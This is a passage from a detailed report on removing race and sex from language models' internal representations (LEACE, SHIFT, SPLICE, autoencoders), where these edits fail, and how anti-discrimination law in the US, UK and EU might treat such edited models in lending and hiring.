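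| Method | What it minimises | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | – | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | Distance between the groups' distributions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | Dependence on gender, in rounds | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | Dependence on gender, in rounds | about 56% | about 61% |
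| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error plus dependence on gender | about 56% | about 74% |

The autoencoder did much better, and it did not use the profession labels. It also kept more accuracy than Obliviator on the activations of three other language models. Profession accuracy was highest on a small LLaMA model, at about 81%, but gender accuracy there was still about 63%.

Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the new list is completely independent of gender, no probe can recover gender and no other information is lost. Real training only approximates these conditions. The proof also assumes that everything else in the activations is independent of the protected characteristic, which is rarely true in lending. The researchers acknowledge that without this independence, it is impossible to erase the characteristic completely and keep all the other information.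 In their simulations, small departures from independence did only a little harm.

The loss of accuracy depends on the model as well as the method. When Akbari and colleagues used profession labels and activations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, they removed gender with only a mild loss of accuracy on profession. They suggest that much of the accuracy lost on BERT is due to how BERT mixes gender with profession, and not necessarily to a link in the real world. The loss also depends on the data. In an experiment with tweets, they made 80% of the happy ones African-American English and 80% of the sad ones standard English. Erasing dialect, which the dataset treats as race, then caused a larger loss of accuracy on sentiment. A lender whose records contain a strong association between race and default should expect a similar loss.

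No method is best in every case. On a balanced version of the tweets, LEOPARD reduced the accuracy of predicting dialect from 88.0% to 57.2%, but it also reduced the accuracy of predicting sentiment from 75.8% to 70.2%. Two older methods did better on both measures, with 53.7% for dialect and 73.9% for sentiment.

### Switching off features one by one

All of these methods need labels for the characteristic they remove, and lenders often have no reliable data on race. The edits are also hard for a person to check, because a direction in 768 dimensions has no obvious meaning. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduces SHIFT, which avoids both problems by having a person read descriptions of individual features and decide which to switch off.

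The method relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into many features, of which only a few are active at once. For activations *x*, it gives

*x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε*

where each *v* is a direction, each *f* is the strength of that feature for the text in question, *b* is a constant, and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as there were activations. Because each feature has such a narrow role, a person can often describe it by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly.

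To make the problem as hard as possible, the researchers used the same biographies but trained a classifier on only male professors and female nurses. Gender and profession were therefore perfectly confounded, and nothing in the training data indicated which one the classifier was supposed to learn. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

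The researchers estimated, for each feature, how much the classifier's performance would change if that feature were set to zero, and used the estimates to pick out 67 features that mattered. A person then looked at the passages that activated each one and the words it made more or less likely, and judged 55 of the 67 to be irrelevant to profession. One of them, for example, promoted language associated with women in biographies of women. The researchers set all 55 to zero, then retrained the classifier on the original biographies of professors and nurses with those features still off.

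| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons off, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

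Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. The original classifier had mostly learned to predict gender. With the features turned off and some retraining, it did almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, even though its own training data included no male nurses or female professors.

The person's judgment also compared well with a statistical choice. When the researchers used the balanced data to pick the 55 features that contributed most to gender accuracy, overall accuracy on profession was the same, but accuracy for the worst-served group was only 62.9%. Using individual neurons instead of features worked much less well, and hardly any neurons in this model were interpretable enough for a person to judge.

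This was a small demonstration in other respects. The model, Pythia-70M, has 70 million parameters, the task involved two professions, and features about gender are easy to tell apart from features about nursing or teaching. A lender's reviewer might instead find a feature that responds to a particular district, or to people who mention sending money to relatives abroad, and somebody would have to decide whether it concerns race or the ability to repay. Sparse autoencoders are also expensive to train. In this case they failed to capture between 1% and 15% of the variation, and the missing part could contain information about gender that no reviewer would see.

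*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review from July 2026, describes automated tools that can scan large collections of text and explain how a model produces particular behaviours. In its account of SHIFT, a person still decides which features to remove.

### Editing models that judge applicants

Karvonen and Marks, whose alumni-network test showed models inferring race from a college, also tested whether a simpler precaution, telling models not to discriminate, was enough. They gave language models real CVs with names and pronouns that suggested different races and sexes. In simple tests, the instruction almost eliminated bias. They then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The bias returned, and interview rates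 differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points.

For the open model Mistral Small 24B, the gap between Black and White candidates grew from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they read a description of Meta's culture and had to answer yes or no. The gap disappeared if the models wrote out their reasoning first, but it came back when the researchers added the top-10% instruction. Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates. Removing the language about diversity from the description made little difference.

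The researchers then edited the four open models internally. They took a separate set of invented texts, found the average activations for each group in every layer, and subtracted one group's average from the other's to get a direction for race and another for sex. Dividing each entry by the standard deviation of that activation stopped a few very large activations from dominating. For a direction *u* of length 1, the edit is

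*v′ = v − (v · u − b)u*

where *v* is the original list of activations and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along *u*. The edit moves every candidate to the midpoint and leaves everything at right angles to *u* unchanged. In the two-activation example, with *u* pointing along *h₁*, it would move both applicants to (4, 9), as LEACE does when the activations are uncorrelated.

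Karvonen and Marks's edit is simpler than LEACE and needs less data, but it has no comparable guarantee. LEACE would ideally have a label for every word fragment, and it is hard to say which fragments of a CV express race. Karvonen and Marks applied their edit to every fragment in every layer. Bias typically fell below 1 percentage point and never exceeded 2.5.

The damage was measured with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Mistral Small lost 0.1 points, Gemma-2 27B lost 0.5, and two Gemma-3 models lost 1.1 and 3.7. Where the models had not been biased, their overall acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. However, an exam score is a crude measure of whether a model still judges candidates well, and all the CVs came from information technology.

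Nguyen and Tan got a smaller improvement with Gemma 2B. Their profiles of invented university applicants listed grade average, number of activities and number of recommendation letters, while those of job applicants listed years of experience, degree and number of referrals. They made four versions of each profile, with names suggesting an Asian, Black, Latino or White applicant, and measured bias by how much the decision varied between versions. The score is 0 if the suggested race never changes the decision and 50 if every profile succeeds with two races and fails with the other two.

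Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its bias score in admissions from 13.5 to 19.6, and adding that discrimination was illegal and unethical raised it to 23.1. Several stronger instructions led the model to reject almost everyone.

The researchers had more success when they edited the race representation directly, replacing its values for each applicant with the average across all races. This reduced the bias score by 57.5% in admissions, to 5.8, and by 37.9% in hiring, from 8.6 to 5.3. Before the edit, Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with White names and about 50% of those with Black names. Afterwards it admitted 57.5% and 62.75% respectively, so the edit slightly overcorrected. In a small LLaMA model, the same edit reduced bias by 32% in admissions but did not work in hiring.

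They also tried deleting the race representation by setting its values to zero. In admissions, this worked even better than averaging and reduced the bias score by 81%. In hiring, the model rejected every applicant, which produced a perfect bias score of 0, so the score needs to be read alongside acceptance rates. When Karvonen and Marks set the race and sex directions to zero in the Gemma-3 models, the models could no longer give valid answers. Later layers are adapted to values in the normal range, and for some models zero is far outside it, so an average or a midpoint is a safer replacement.

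In these studies, Gemma 2B favoured White and Asian applicants, while the larger models favoured Black candidates over White ones. Neutralising the race feature would therefore help Black applicants in Gemma 2B but lead to fewer interviews for them in the larger models.

### Building a model from approved features only

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, build a list of allowed features from scratch instead of trying to erase forbidden ones from everything a model knows. They worked with the admissions staff of a master's programme in public policy to write down 396 criteria that the staff considered important, covering matters such as coursework, work experience and the content of recommendation letters. A language model scored every application on each criterion, and a simple statistical model used those scores, called rubric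 embeddings, to predict how the staff would rate the applicant.

The researchers compared this with the common practice of turning the documents into general-purpose text embeddings, lists of numbers much like BERT's. The data were 1,112 real applications, which the staff had rated from 4 to 20. To simulate biased training data, they raised men's ratings by an average of *b* points and lowered women's by the same amount, with *b* between 0 and 2.5. They then measured bias by editing each application to look as though it came from a man or a woman and comparing the predicted ratings.

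For the ordinary text embeddings, their theory predicts that men's advantage will be

*−0.64 + 2b × 0.91*

The 0.91 measures how strongly the edits changed the model's estimate of the applicant's sex, on a scale from 0 to 1. At *b* = 2.5, the formula predicts an advantage of about 3.9 points for men, and a policy of admitting the top 20% accepted almost no women. The measured bias broadly followed the formula's predictions. The −0.64 means the model slightly favoured women even when trained on the original ratings. Isley and colleagues think this happened because the embeddings missed some relevant facts that were more common among women, so the model used sex as a substitute for them.

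The models built on the rubric showed almost no bias at any value of *b*. A model could identify an applicant's sex from the ordinary embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%. Rewriting the documents to hide names, pronouns and similar clues lowered this to 81.3%, and using the rubric scores instead lowered it to 61.7%. The scores therefore still contained some information about sex, as one would expect if men and women differ in their coursework or careers.

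The researchers also tried a form of linear erasure, which made every feature in the text embeddings uncorrelated with sex. The class admitted this way had lower original ratings than the class admitted using the rubric, and some bias remained. They attribute the lower ratings to erasure pushing admission rates for men and women towards equality, even if one group has more of the qualifications the programme wants. Adding the ordinary embeddings to the rubric made the model better at predicting the artificially biased ratings and worse at predicting the original ones.

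This result favours the rubric partly because Isley and colleagues treat the staff's ratings as the truth, and the rubric records what the same staff look for. The study also covers only one programme. A lender's staff may not be able to list everything that predicts default, and leaving out something important would reduce accuracy or introduce a new bias.

A rubric also cannot stop biased training data from distorting the weight on an approved feature. In another simulation, the researchers raised the ratings of applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric model still treated male and female versions of the same application alike, but because the rubric included degree subject, the quality of the admitted class declined as the artificial advantage grew.

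## What survives erasure and what is lost

After erasing race from its model, a lender usually checks that a probe can no longer predict applicants' race. Even if the model passes, its activations may still carry race in a way the probe cannot detect, later layers may reconstruct it, and the edit may fail when the application form changes. Erasure also destroys some of the information that predicts default, and the edited model can treat some groups worse than before.

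### Probes that read more than averages

Suppose erasure has given two equally large groups the same average on some activation. The values follow a bell curve in each group, but with a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 3 in the second. A linear probe trained on this activation learns to ignore it and is right half the time. But values far from the average mostly belong to the second group. The two curves cross at a distance from the average of

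*√(9/4 × ln 3) ≈ 1.57*

A rule that assigns everyone more than 1.57 from the average, in either direction, to the second group correctly classifies 88% of the first group and 60% of the second, or 74% overall. Even a single cut-off at 1.57 above the average would be right 62% of the time, although ordinary training would not find it.

Researchers have known about this kind of problem since at least 2019, when Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg published "Lipstick on a Pig". The paper examined methods for removing gender from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that older systems used to represent words. The methods left the words' clusters in place, so "nurse" still lay close to "receptionist" and other jobs associated with women.

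Later methods also leave some of the information behind. Akbari and colleagues tested several of them with ten probes of two kinds and used the highest accuracy that any probe reached. On the biographies, after the best method before their own was applied, probes could still predict gender with accuracy 8 percentage points above guessing for standard BERT, and 14 points above guessing for a version they had trained further to predict professions.

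The choice of probe can change whether information appears to survive erasure. In one experiment, neural-network probes did no better than guessing, while a support vector machine, which classifies people by their similarity to known cases, was right about 80% of the time. When the researchers compressed the activations, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The uncompressed activations had also contained the information, but in a form that made the neural networks hard to train.

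The last traces also take the longest to remove. Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, needed about 480 seconds to erase gender from BERT's representations of biographies without using profession labels. Two thirds of that time went to reducing gender-prediction accuracy from 60% to the level of guessing. A lender might be tempted to stop at 60%, but Simai and colleagues warn that too little erasure can give a false sense of protection.

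An audit can also mislead if it tests an edit on the same applicants used to calculate it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear probe fails by construction on the applicants used to calculate a LEACE edit, so its failure is no evidence about new applicants. Among new applicants, some difference between the groups' average activations will remain, and it tends to be larger when the model has many activations and the lender knows the race of few applicants.

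### Race among applicants with the same outcome

Equalising the averages across all applicants can guarantee that race stays readable within smaller groups. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves this for any linear score that still predicts the outcome, provided the outcome is associated with race.

Suppose 30% of a lender's Black applicants and 10% of its White applicants would default. The model's risk score is 10 points higher, on average, for defaulters than for repayers of the same race. If Black repayers average *m₁* and White repayers average *m₀*, the averages for all Black and all White applicants are *m₁* + 3 and *m₀* + 1. Erasure makes these equal, so *m₁* must be 2 points lower than *m₀*. In general,

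*m₁ − m₀ = −(π₁ − π₀) × d*

where π₁ and π₀ are the two default rates and *d* is the gap between defaulters and repayers. Among people who would repay, Black applicants now look safer than White ones, and the same is true among people who would default.

The formula also indicates which mistakes the edited model will make. On average, a Black defaulter scores only 8 points more than a White repayer, while a White defaulter scores 12 points more than a Black repayer, so the lender will confuse the first pair more often.

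The paper tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The model had to detect a collapsed lung, and the characteristic to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of images without, so someone who knew only the diagnosis could predict the tube with an AUC of about 0.89. After erasure with LEACE, probes could still detect which patients had a tube among those with the same diagnosis. Probes without access to the diagnosis scored below 0.89, so an auditor who used only those might have concluded that the activations revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis.

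The paper's alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages separately within each outcome. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost to LEACE. For the lender, it would mean equal average scores for Black and White repayers, and for Black and White defaulters. But Black applicants as a whole would still have higher average risk scores than White applicants, because more of them default in this example. No linear score that predicts default can have equal averages both within each outcome and overall, so the lender has to choose between them.

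### Rebuilding race in later layers

Editing one layer does not stop the next from computing race again. Take the city where church schools have mostly Black pupils in the east and mostly White pupils in the west, while state schools have the reverse. Let one activation be 1 for church schools and −1 for state schools, and another be 1 for the east and −1 for the west. If the numbers balance, both groups average 0 on each activation, so LEACE does not change them. But the product of the two activations is 1 for most Black applicants and −1 for most White ones, and a neural network can easily compute it.

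When a person switches off features one by one, a later layer may be able to approximate a removed feature without multiplying other features together. For example, a reviewer might remove a feature that responds to race but keep features for particular districts and schools. A weighted sum of those could approximate the removed feature.

The weights in later layers are fixed, so they will rebuild race only if they already calculate it from the remaining features. Some networks represent race in more than one place. In Gemma 2B, the swaps that Nguyen and Tan used to change an applicant's apparent race worked up to 85% of the time at the last word fragment of the prompt and up to 66% at the last fragment of the applicant's name. Their debiasing edit changed only the end of the prompt, in one layer, so later layers could still read race from the name. This may be one reason some bias remained.

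Retraining may let a model use an erased feature again, because it adjusts the weights to exploit any information that reduces error. On the biographies, part of the gap between men and women that LEACE had closed returned when researchers retrained the profession classifier on the edited activations. This evidence is indirect, because nobody traced an estimate of gender through the retrained classifier.

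### When the prompt changes

Nguyen and Tan also tested whether race directions found in one setting would work in another. Directions found in university admissions worked fairly well in hiring. Averaging the values along them reduced Gemma's bias score from 7.3 to 2.7 and raised the acceptance rate by about 4 percentage points.

They failed when the researchers presented the university applicants' details as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph. The bias score fell from 9.5 to 3.1, but only because Gemma rejected almost everyone. Its acceptance rate fell from 42% to about 1% for applicants with Asian names, and from 37% to 5% for those with Black names. But the sample prompts differ in more than layout. The paragraph version describes a university that accepts 1% of applicants and tells the model to be very selective, while the list version gives an acceptance rate of 20% and tells it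 to consider carefully.

In a third test, the prompt stated each applicant's race. Gemma, which had favoured White names, now admitted 19% of White applicants, compared with 57% to 71% of the other groups. Averaging along the race directions reduced the bias score from 22.3 to 4.8. But averaging the layer's entire activations reduced it to 5.1, so the improvement may have depended little on the race directions. In the small LLaMA model, the edits did not meaningfully reduce bias in any new setting.

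In other models, an edit can transfer to new kinds of text. Karvonen and Marks took their race direction from a separate set of invented texts, and it worked on real CVs in four larger models. But a lender that redesigns its form or starts accepting applications by chat cannot assume that an old edit still works. It would have to check both approval rates and bias.

### What the task loses

If default rates differ by race, complete erasure limits accuracy. Suppose again that 30% of Black applicants and 10% of White applicants would default, and that the two groups are equally large. A prediction that is independent of race must flag the same share of each group, say *q*. It will be wrong for at least |*q* − 30%| of Black applicants and |*q* − 10%| of White applicants. For any *q*, these errors affect at least 10% of all applicants, even if the model could have predicted every default without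 erasure.

There is also a limit on how much information of any kind can survive. Let *X* be the original activations, *C* the characteristic and *Z* the edited activations. If *Z* is a fixed function of *X* and independent of *C*, the information it keeps is

*I(X; Z) = H(Z) = H(Z | C) ≤ H(X | C)*

where *H* measures uncertainty in bits. Simai and colleagues prove that their autoencoder would reach this limit under ideal conditions. The unavoidable loss sounds small. If half the applicants are Black and the activations reveal race with certainty, it is one bit. But that bit may overlap with what the lender needs to predict default.

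Often, no edit can reach the limit either. Suppose Black applicants are split evenly between two activation patterns, and White applicants evenly among three others. An edit that replaces each pattern with a fixed new one can give any new pattern to none, half or all of the Black applicants, and to none, a third, two thirds or all of the White applicants. Erasing race requires these shares to match, which they do only at none and all, so the edit must give everyone the same pattern and lose all the information. Adding randomness would save some information, but two people with identical applications could then get different scores.

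*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies this maximum and the conditions that the data and erasure function must meet for perfect erasure. Its method guarantees perfect erasure only if the activations take a finite number of values with a known distribution. According to the paper, this distribution may be hard to estimate from little data. That would be a problem for most lenders.

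Akbari and colleagues measured how the loss grows as erasure proceeds. They used happy and sad tweets written in African-American or standard English. In one version of the data, half of the happy tweets and half of the sad ones were in African-American English. In the others, they raised that share for happy tweets and lowered it by the same amount for sad ones. The table gives sentiment accuracy at successive stages of erasure, defined by how accurately probes could still predict dialect.

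| Happy tweets in African-American English | Before erasure | Dialect accuracy 75% | Dialect accuracy 65% | Dialect accuracy 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 74.7% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 73.9% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 70.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

Erasure barely reduced performance when dialect and sentiment were unrelated. In the most skewed data, performance fell by more than 14 percentage points, mostly in the later stages. The researchers attribute this drop to Obliviator's use of a skewed sample, which misrepresented how dialect and sentiment are related. A lender's records have a similar weakness, because they cover only the people it chose to lend to.

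In return, the classifier treated the dialects more equally. In the most skewed data, the difference in how often it gave each dialect a particular label fell from 37.5 to 6.7 percentage points.

Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, tried to reduce this cost with SPLICE, the method that later work calls SPLINCE. An edit *P* must meet two conditions:

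*P × Cov(x, race) = 0 and P × Cov(x, default) = Cov(x, default)*

The first constraint equalises the groups' averages, as LEACE does. The second preserves every activation's covariance with default. Both can hold only if the activations' covariances with group membership and their covariances with default, each taken as a list, do not point in the same direction.

SPLICE differs greatly from LEACE when the characteristic and the task are closely linked. In one set of biographies, 90% of the men were professors and 90% of the women were not. LEACE preserved only 7% of the covariance between the activations and being a professor, measured by squared length, while SPLICE preserved all of it. Classifiers retrained on such data were more accurate with SPLICE, including for the group with the lowest accuracy.

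The researchers also tested whether they could remove stereotypes about jobs from Llama models while keeping facts about words, such as that "waitress" refers to a woman. In Llama 2 7B before editing, a one-point rise in a job's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.6. SPLICE reduced this to 0.8, close to the neutral value of 1. SPLICE also raised the corresponding figure for factual gender from 15.7 to 24.3, whereas LEACE lowered it to 12.1. When the researchers edited the last nine layers, SPLICE raised it to 78, about five times its original value, so a method can preserve the covariance and still change the model's behaviour.

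SPLICE leaves much of the bias in place. On the full set of 28 professions, the gap between men and women in correct identification was 14.2 percentage points before erasure, 12.4 after SPLICE and 12.1 after LEACE. When the researchers retrained the last layer, the gap was 13.3 with SPLICE and 13.1 with LEACE. Holsteg and colleagues also prove that the two methods give identical predictions if the user retrains a linear classifier without any penalty on large weights. The extra information that SPLICE preserves therefore helps mainly when the user leaves the last layer alone or retrains it with such a penalty. The conflict described in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also applies to SPLICE. If race and default are associated, race must remain linearly readable among repayers, defaulters or both.

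### How blindness can backfire

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found a case where a model seems to be fairer if it represents race, contrary to the assumption behind erasure. They compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with its aligned version, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts about stereotypes of Black people. Explicit prompts asked how much the model agreed that, for example, black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". Implicit prompts asked it to pair the words "black" and "white" with such objects, or with words for guilt or unpleasantness. An unbiased model should reject almost all the explicit statements, and about half of its implicit pairings should be stereotypical.

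Alignment reduced explicit bias from 49.6% to 8.1% but raised implicit bias from 64.1% to 91.4%. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", the aligned model's implicit bias was 38.5%. With an explanation that the words referred to colours, it was 93.6%, about the same as without one. The aligned model therefore behaved as though the ambiguous words meant colours.

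To test whether the model also represented "black" and "white" that way, the researchers used the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied its activations for the two words into a new prompt, which asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. The score was the change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race", so a positive score means that the activations pointed towards colour. The aligned model scored 0.188 on the ambiguous prompts, 0.189 when the prompt specified colours and −0.345 with names. The base model scored −0.022 on the ambiguous prompts, so its activations left both meanings open.

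Sun and colleagues suggest that the model applies its safety training only when it represents race. They tested this by adding race instead of removing it. Replacing the activations for "black" and "white" with ones from a prompt about race lowered implicit bias in the aligned 8B model from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated the words as racial terms lowered it to about 42%, and fine-tuning only the first 20 of the model's 32 layers worked just as well. Training those layers alone also reduced explicit bias from 61.1% to 11.5%, but the share of explicit prompts the model didn't answer clearly rose from 0.7% to 3.7%. That share was about 17% when they fine-tuned the later layers or all of them.

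Many revolvers really are black, so if the model reads the words as colours, some of its pairings may have nothing to do with people. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. That is a reasonable standard for text the public will read, but it does not show that the model would treat a Black applicant worse. The study also covers only one ambiguous pair of words in one family of models, and the blindness was caused by ordinary alignment training, not an erasure method.

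A lender has reason to be cautious about erasing race from a model. If the model's safeguards depend on recognising race, erasure could disable them while leaving other biased associations in place. In the hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks, however, neutralising race removed most of the bias. The effect of erasure probably depends on whether the model's race feature mainly contributes to discrimination or helps prevent it.

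Blindness can also do harm in an ordinary statistical model, when the same fact means different things for different groups. Suppose a lender has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, and 100 of the men and 300 of the women have a gap in their job history. The men with a gap usually lost a job, and 20% of them default. The women with a gap usually took time off to raise children, and 8% of them default. The lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 10%, and everyone without a gap is below that.

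A model given applicants' sex would refuse the 100 men with gaps and no women. A model without that information has to give all 400 people with gaps the same estimated default rate, 11% (44 defaults out of 400), and it refuses them all. The refusal rate for women rises from 0% to 30% while the rate for men stays at 10%, so the difference between the sexes doubles from 10 to 20 percentage points, and women are now refused more often than men. Completely erasing sex from a neural network would have the same effect, because later layers could no longer treat a gap differently for men and women.

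Excluding protected traits from a model does not always harm the group that the law is mainly meant to protect. In an audit by Coots and colleagues, a lending model that excluded race and sex disadvantaged women but favoured Black borrowers.

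## Whether erasure satisfies the law or hides a breach

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether a firm is allowed or required to erase a protected characteristic from a model's internal activity. Enforcement has mostly concerned inputs and outcomes. In 2022, for example, Meta settled a case over housing advertisements on Facebook by agreeing to stop targeting them by characteristics such as race and gender, as *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* recounts. A lender that edits its model has to infer its legal position from rules courts made for other situations.

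### Direct discrimination after the edit

Direct discrimination depends on the reason for a decision, so an edit that stops the model from using its estimate of race removes whatever most resembled a forbidden reason. This may matter less for an American lender, because the federal credit rule requires intent and a race feature that arose in training probably did not break the rule. The edit mainly protects a lender that had found the feature and would otherwise have to explain why it kept it. Applicants whom the model refused before the edit keep any claims they had, and the lender's own search for the feature is evidence that the feature existed.

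In Britain and the EU, a lender can discriminate directly without intending to. Settled British law treats a criterion that corresponds exactly with a protected characteristic as that characteristic, and a model can still use such a criterion after an edit that equalises averages. Suppose a lender uses LEACE to erase sex, and half of its male and half of its female applicants are married. The edited model might score wives 4 points lower than otherwise identical husbands, and single women 4 points higher than otherwise identical single men. The averages for men and women match, which is all LEACE guarantees. But if a wife is refused and would be approved after changing "wife" to "husband" on the form, she has a strong claim of direct sex discrimination, and she can make it without mentioning the model's activations.

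Evidence of a thorough edit would be more useful in a case like *CHEZ*, where the facts raise a presumption of discrimination and the firm must prove that ethnicity played no part. Whether evidence about activations can meet that burden is an open question.

### Indirect discrimination after the edit

The law on indirect discrimination is concerned with effects, so removing race from a model's internal representations is not by itself a defence for a lender. Linear erasure may not equalise approval rates. Suppose risk scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 in both groups, but the standard deviation is 10 in one group and 20 in the other. If the lender approves everyone who scores below 40, it approves 16% of the first group and 31% of the second. That would fail the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, and the lender would have to justify the difference.

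An edited model may matter more when a claimant cites it as a less discriminatory alternative that a lender could have used. Fagan argues that a firm should remove any proxy whose removal does not reduce accuracy. In his example, an employer uses a model that considers degree subject to hire 100 people, and it selects 60 men and 40 women. Without degree subject, the model selects 50 of each. The projected profit is $20 million either way, so the employer can hardly call the field necessary. The same reasoning would apply to a race feature that a lender could erase without losing accuracy. Usually, though, the edit will reduce accuracy somewhat. Fagan suggests that courts might treat small differences as "practical equivalence", but no court has adopted that standard for models.

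The edited model may also have disparities of its own. Banks and colleagues point out that a model can be judged by its selection rates, by each type of error, or by whether a score means the same thing for each group, and that a model that satisfies one measure typically fails another. They expect disparate-impact claims to involve several competing disparities, which existing doctrine gives judges little help in weighing. Erasure replaces one set of disparities with another, since equalising scores across all applicants can make them unequal among those who would repay.

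### Duties to look for bias

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require providers of credit-scoring models to examine their data for bias and take appropriate measures against it. Erasure might be one such measure, but no standard or ruling yet defines what counts as appropriate, and erasure changes the model while leaving the data as biased as before. A provider that erased race without first examining its data would have skipped a step the Act explicitly requires.

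American lenders have no comparable general duty under the credit statute. One consumer group reminded the CFPB that Congress amended the statute in 1996 to encourage lenders to test themselves and correct what they found. The agency nonetheless says that liability for effects compels lenders to run fair lending analyses, among other things, and it worries that these analyses lead them to change outcomes by race. A bank operating on both continents could therefore be required to run a test on one that a regulator on the other views with suspicion.

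### The case that fitting an eraser is unequal treatment

To erase race from a model, a lender usually has to label a sample of applicants by race, choose race as the thing to remove, and judge the result by comparing racial groups. It can then score new applicants without knowing anyone's race. American lawyers disagree about whether using race in the erasure makes the later scoring unlawful.

*Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam, is the main authority for thinking that erasure might itself break the law. As the Office of Legal Counsel notes, the city lost because it could not show a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. An employer that edited its hiring model to narrow a racial gap might have to meet the same standard. It would then need good evidence that its old model was unlawful,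 which few employers would want to assemble. A lender that makes personal loans may be in a weaker position, because the federal credit rule no longer recognises claims based on effects. Unless it can rely on state law, the lender cannot say that it edited its model to avoid such a claim. Erasing sex raises the same problem, because an appeals court extended the reasoning of *Ricci* to sex in *United States v. Brennan* (2011).

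In the other main authority, *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that race-based admissions programmes are unlawful if they lack measurable objectives, use race negatively and through stereotypes, and have no meaningful end point. It also warned universities that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". An eraser does better than Harvard on the first count, since a lender can measure whether the model still uses race. It does worse on the others, because the edit will lower some applicants' scores and stays in place until somebody removes it. The case does not directly govern private lenders, but the CFPB cited it, along with Justice Scalia's opinion in *Ricci*, when it warned that liability for effects pushes lenders into "balancing of race". The agency presented this as a constitutional concern and did not rule on any particular technique.

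The Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies and non-profit groups, saw a similar danger in methods that adjust a model using a protected attribute. It compared them to a points system in admissions and warned that courts might call them "algorithmic affirmative action". *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (Bent, 2020) examines whether an employer may give an algorithm data on race to counteract the disparate impact it would otherwise have. Bent thought the answer was unclear and expected courts to face the question soon. According to Fagan, Bent would require the usual justifications for affirmative action. Employers now have less official guidance on those justifications. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission withdrew its nearly 40-year-old guidance on when affirmative action is appropriate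 on June 30, 2026, three weeks after the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion on hiring.

### The case that it is not

Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, thinks a court should ask whether a race-aware method discriminates at all before asking whether it can be justified as affirmative action, which is where scholars such as Bent start. Treating every such method as discrimination implies that the model was neutral until somebody considered race. Kim thinks it was not, because its makers had already chosen what it would learn and from what data. If the lender's first model overcharged Black borrowers for reasons unrelated to repayment, White borrowers had no right to the advantage this gave them.

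The lender can add that the finished model applies one rule to everybody, so two people who submit identical forms get identical scores, whatever their race. *Stretching Human Laws* (Harned and Wallach, 2019) defends methods that use protected data in training but not in decisions. It compares them to auditing procedures that the law already accepts. The comparison works best when the lender audits a model, finds that it uses race and stops it from doing so, and less well when the lender keeps adjusting the model until approval rates match across races.

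Hellman's *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* divides equal protection into two commitments. One forbids treating people differently by race, and the other forbids governments from intending to harm a group. On this reading, wanting to stop a model from penalising Black applicants is not the same as intending to harm White ones, so the remaining question is whether the edited model treats anyone differently by race. The Office of Legal Counsel would disagree, because it regards even neutral actions meant to alter the racial balance as discrimination against whichever group is "balanced down".

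Banks and colleagues separate three things that a court could easily confuse: a model may produce unequal outcomes, it may do so through proxies for race, and a person may pay attention to the inequality in order to reduce it. Only the third involves a person considering race, so only the third is exposed to the Supreme Court's idea of a colour-blind Constitution. Oddly, a model's reconstruction of race may be allowed because nobody intended it, while the engineer who removes it has to explain why. Banks and colleagues describe where the current Court's reasoning may lead, but they do not think the Constitution should be read this way.

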